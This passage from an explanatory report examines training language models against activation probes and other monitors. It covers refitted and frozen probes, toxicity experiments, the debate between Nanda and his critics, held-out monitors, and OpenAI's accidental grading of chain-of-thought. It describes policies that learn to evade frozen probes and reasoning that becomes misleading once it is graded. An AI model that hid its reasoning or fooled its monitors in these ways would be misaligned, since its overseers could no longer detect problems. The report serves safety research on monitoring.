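Refitting the probe mattered far more than the method used to refit it. For comparison, DPO on 750 pairs of answers brought the harm score to 0.15 for Mistral and 0.52 for Llama. Meta's original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its safety training intact, scored 0.09.

General ability fell modestly, partly because the researchers considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the starting model's average score on three benchmarks. Instruction following fell most, by up to 9 percentage points, though a test of 100 prompts is too small to measure a change of that size precisely.

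The trained policies also behaved oddly despite their low harm scores. They almost never refused. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama policy described a "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A probe can penalise harmful answers without specifying what a good answer would look like.

### Later fine-tuning can undo the training

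The improvement disappeared after a small amount of further fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned four of the trained Llama policies on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harm score of the policy trained against the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of Meta's original model only from 0.11 to 0.12.

They suggest, but did not test, that the new fine-tuning overrode a small change to a model that was still harmful underneath. If so, the result may not apply to a policy that also has conventional safety training. But developers who train a policy against a probe should expect to check the behaviour after every later update and perhaps repeat the training, so they need to keep the probe's labelled examples even after they stop using the probe as a monitor.

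### What a new probe can still detect

On held-out answers from BeaverTails, the AUROC of a new probe never fell by more than 0.04, even in the runs where the policy had evaded a frozen one. On the starting model's answers to the fine-tuning prompts, it fell further only for the Mistral policy trained against the updated polytope, from 0.97 to 0.91. Most of the information a probe needs was therefore still in the activations. The frozen probe's main problem was probably its threshold, since both groups of scores had moved in the same direction.

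This is good evidence that developers can fit a replacement, but it may leave out the hardest cases. In the main test, the trained policy processed answers taken from BeaverTails. The test didn't measure how well a new probe detects the harmful answers that the policy still writes itself. Training failed to remove those answers, so they could be harder to detect than a random sample of harmful text.

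The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe and 70% with the non-linear polytope. They picked the best version of each policy using the same 100 prompts, which somewhat inflates these gains.

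New dishonesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used to fit them. On MASK, a new probe scored 0.73 before policy training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training lowered the score only slightly, but the probe was already a weak monitor for that kind of dishonesty.

### Two ways to train against toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two of the ways to use a score to train a policy. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, reply to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled the replies, and the researchers fitted each probe on 500 of them.

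In the DPO method, the model wrote five replies to each comment. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. In a baseline, the text classifier chose the pairs directly.

In the second method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a frozen probe penalised toxic activations. With $p(h)$ for the probability of toxicity that the probe gives to the activations $h$, training lowered

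$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, p(h).$$

This could help developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without copying its tone. The baseline was the same training without the penalty.

After training with each method, the researchers checked the probes used in training, probes held out from training, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
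|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The starting model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of the comments. DPO therefore reduced toxicity, while the penalty at most made it rise less. The difference between 38% and 35% is three replies out of 100, with one training run each, so the penalty may have had no effect.

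Detection still worked after both kinds of probe training. The penalty lowered the training probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942, and a new probe scored 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the old probe's scores fell but stayed in much the same order. If so, a new threshold would restore most of the lost performance.

Their most surprising result is that probes worked better after DPO with probe labels than with classifier labels. They suggest that training on probe labels favors keeping the features that the probe uses. This is doubtful, because DPO uses only the two replies and which one was preferred, so the model never receives the probe's score or any gradient through it. Noise is a simpler explanation. Only about one reply in nine was toxic after classifier-based DPO, which leaves few positive examples for fitting and testing a probe. Noise would also explain why the new probes did worse than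 the held-out ones after classifier-based DPO, when fitting to the current activations should normally help.

### The case for training with monitors, and the case against

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on this kind of training in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (Nanda, 2026). He argues that activations might make it easier to specify goals that are hard to specify from outputs alone, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not because the model knows it is being tested. Nanda also points out that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to accept this for outputs but forbid it for activations.

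Critics of training against interpretability tools, some of whom call it "the most forbidden technique", want to keep those tools as a test that the policy has never trained on. In replies to Nanda's post, one critic argues that developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the activations, but those who train on the activations may have nothing left to check. The same critic expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it hides bad behaviour, and thinks companies should instead have to prove that it doesn't.

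A simple calculation shows what each side is weighing. Suppose half of all policies have some hidden problem, and a monitor stays quiet on 10% of those and on 95% of the others. If the monitor has only watched, a quiet reading lowers the chance of a problem from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If developers train every policy until the monitor stops flagging it, the monitor's output is the same whether or not the problem remains. The risk then depends on how often training removes the problem instead of hiding it, which developers can't learn from the monitor. If training removes nine problems in ten, the risk is 5%, which is better than 9.5%. If it removes half of them, the risk is 25%.

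Nanda replies that interpretability covers many tools, and that training against one needn't break the others. He adds that nobody has yet shown that these tools are reliable enough to serve as the final test, so critics may be protecting something of limited value.

Nanda worries that refitting a probe repeatedly during training puts pressure on the policy to become hard to probe at all, and he expects a frozen probe to do less damage. The harmfulness experiments showed little sign of this, since new probes worked about equally well after all three schedules. However, some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers fitted a new probe at every step, and 50 steps is a short run. The results show that refitting can be safe for a while on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they can't rule out Nanda's concern about longer training.

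### Keeping some monitors out of training

One compromise is to train against some probes and save others for checking the result. How much this helps depends on how different the saved probes are from the ones used in training.

Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes on separate sets of replies and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weight vectors. Suppose every pair has exactly this similarity and all the vectors have the same length. If training shifts the activations along one probe's direction until its score falls by 4, a held-out probe's score falls by 1.

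Training against all ten probes makes the held-out one less independent. The shift now follows the average of the ten directions, which contains what the probes have in common. For each unit of shift along that average, a training probe's score falls in proportion to

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.25}{10} = 0.325,$$

and a held-out probe's in proportion to 0.25. When the training probes' scores have fallen by 4, the held-out probe's has fallen by about 3.1. A larger set of training probes is harder to escape, but a policy that does escape it will probably escape similar held-out probes too. Wehner and Fritz's high AUROC for held-out probes doesn't rule this out, because AUROC ignores a shift that affects every reply equally.

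Probes with very different weights can give identical scores. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe reads only the first while another reads only the second. The probes' weights have a similarity of zero, but their scores are always the same. Developers should therefore compare the mistakes the probes make on the current policy's answers rather than the probes' weights.

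Shared labels are another problem. In the toxicity experiments, one text classifier labelled the examples for every probe and also measured how toxic the trained model was. If that classifier misses sarcastic insults, the training probes, the held-out probes and the final test may all miss them.

A held-out monitor that uses different information, such as a text classifier, is a better choice. In the harmfulness experiments, a judge that read only text revealed the failure of the frozen probes. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and an external classifier made less similar mistakes than two external classifiers did. But text is least useful for problems that don't show in the output, which are the main reason for using probes. Tests like MASK can help with those problems because they compare a policy's answers across situations.

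Developers can also make a held-out monitor less useful without putting it in a training loss. Suppose a training method produces the hidden problem 95% of the time, and developers repeat the training until the monitor from the earlier calculation doesn't flag the policy. About two-thirds of the policies they accept will still have the problem. Discarding flagged runs is a slow way of training against the monitor, because it selects for policies the monitor misses. If developers instead find and fix the cause of each flag, they learn more from the monitor and select less for policies that evade it.

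### What OpenAI does

OpenAI applies a similar separation to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a policy writes before its answer or action. OpenAI's monitors read this reasoning, but it aims not to grade it during reinforcement learning. As OpenAI explains in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a policy whose reward depends on its reasoning may learn to make that reasoning misleading.

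OpenAI accidentally gave graders, the language models whose scores help set the reward, access to the chain of thought in some training of recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's account of this in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether the grading had damaged monitoring. Developers can evidently train against a monitor's input by accident, so they need records of what each grader could read in each run.

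According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring system OpenAI expanded in August also includes activation classifiers.

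Outside organisations will check some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so. OpenAI says it will give Apollo training checkpoints, records of training interventions and the behaviour that monitors flagged. Those records could show whether a monitor's scores influenced training, which is impossible to tell from its current readings.

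Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. In *Intentional design*, Goodfire argues for using interpretability tools to shape training, an approach in which it has a commercial interest. Developers who adopt this approach will need to decide before each run which tools may influence the policy and which to keep for checking it.
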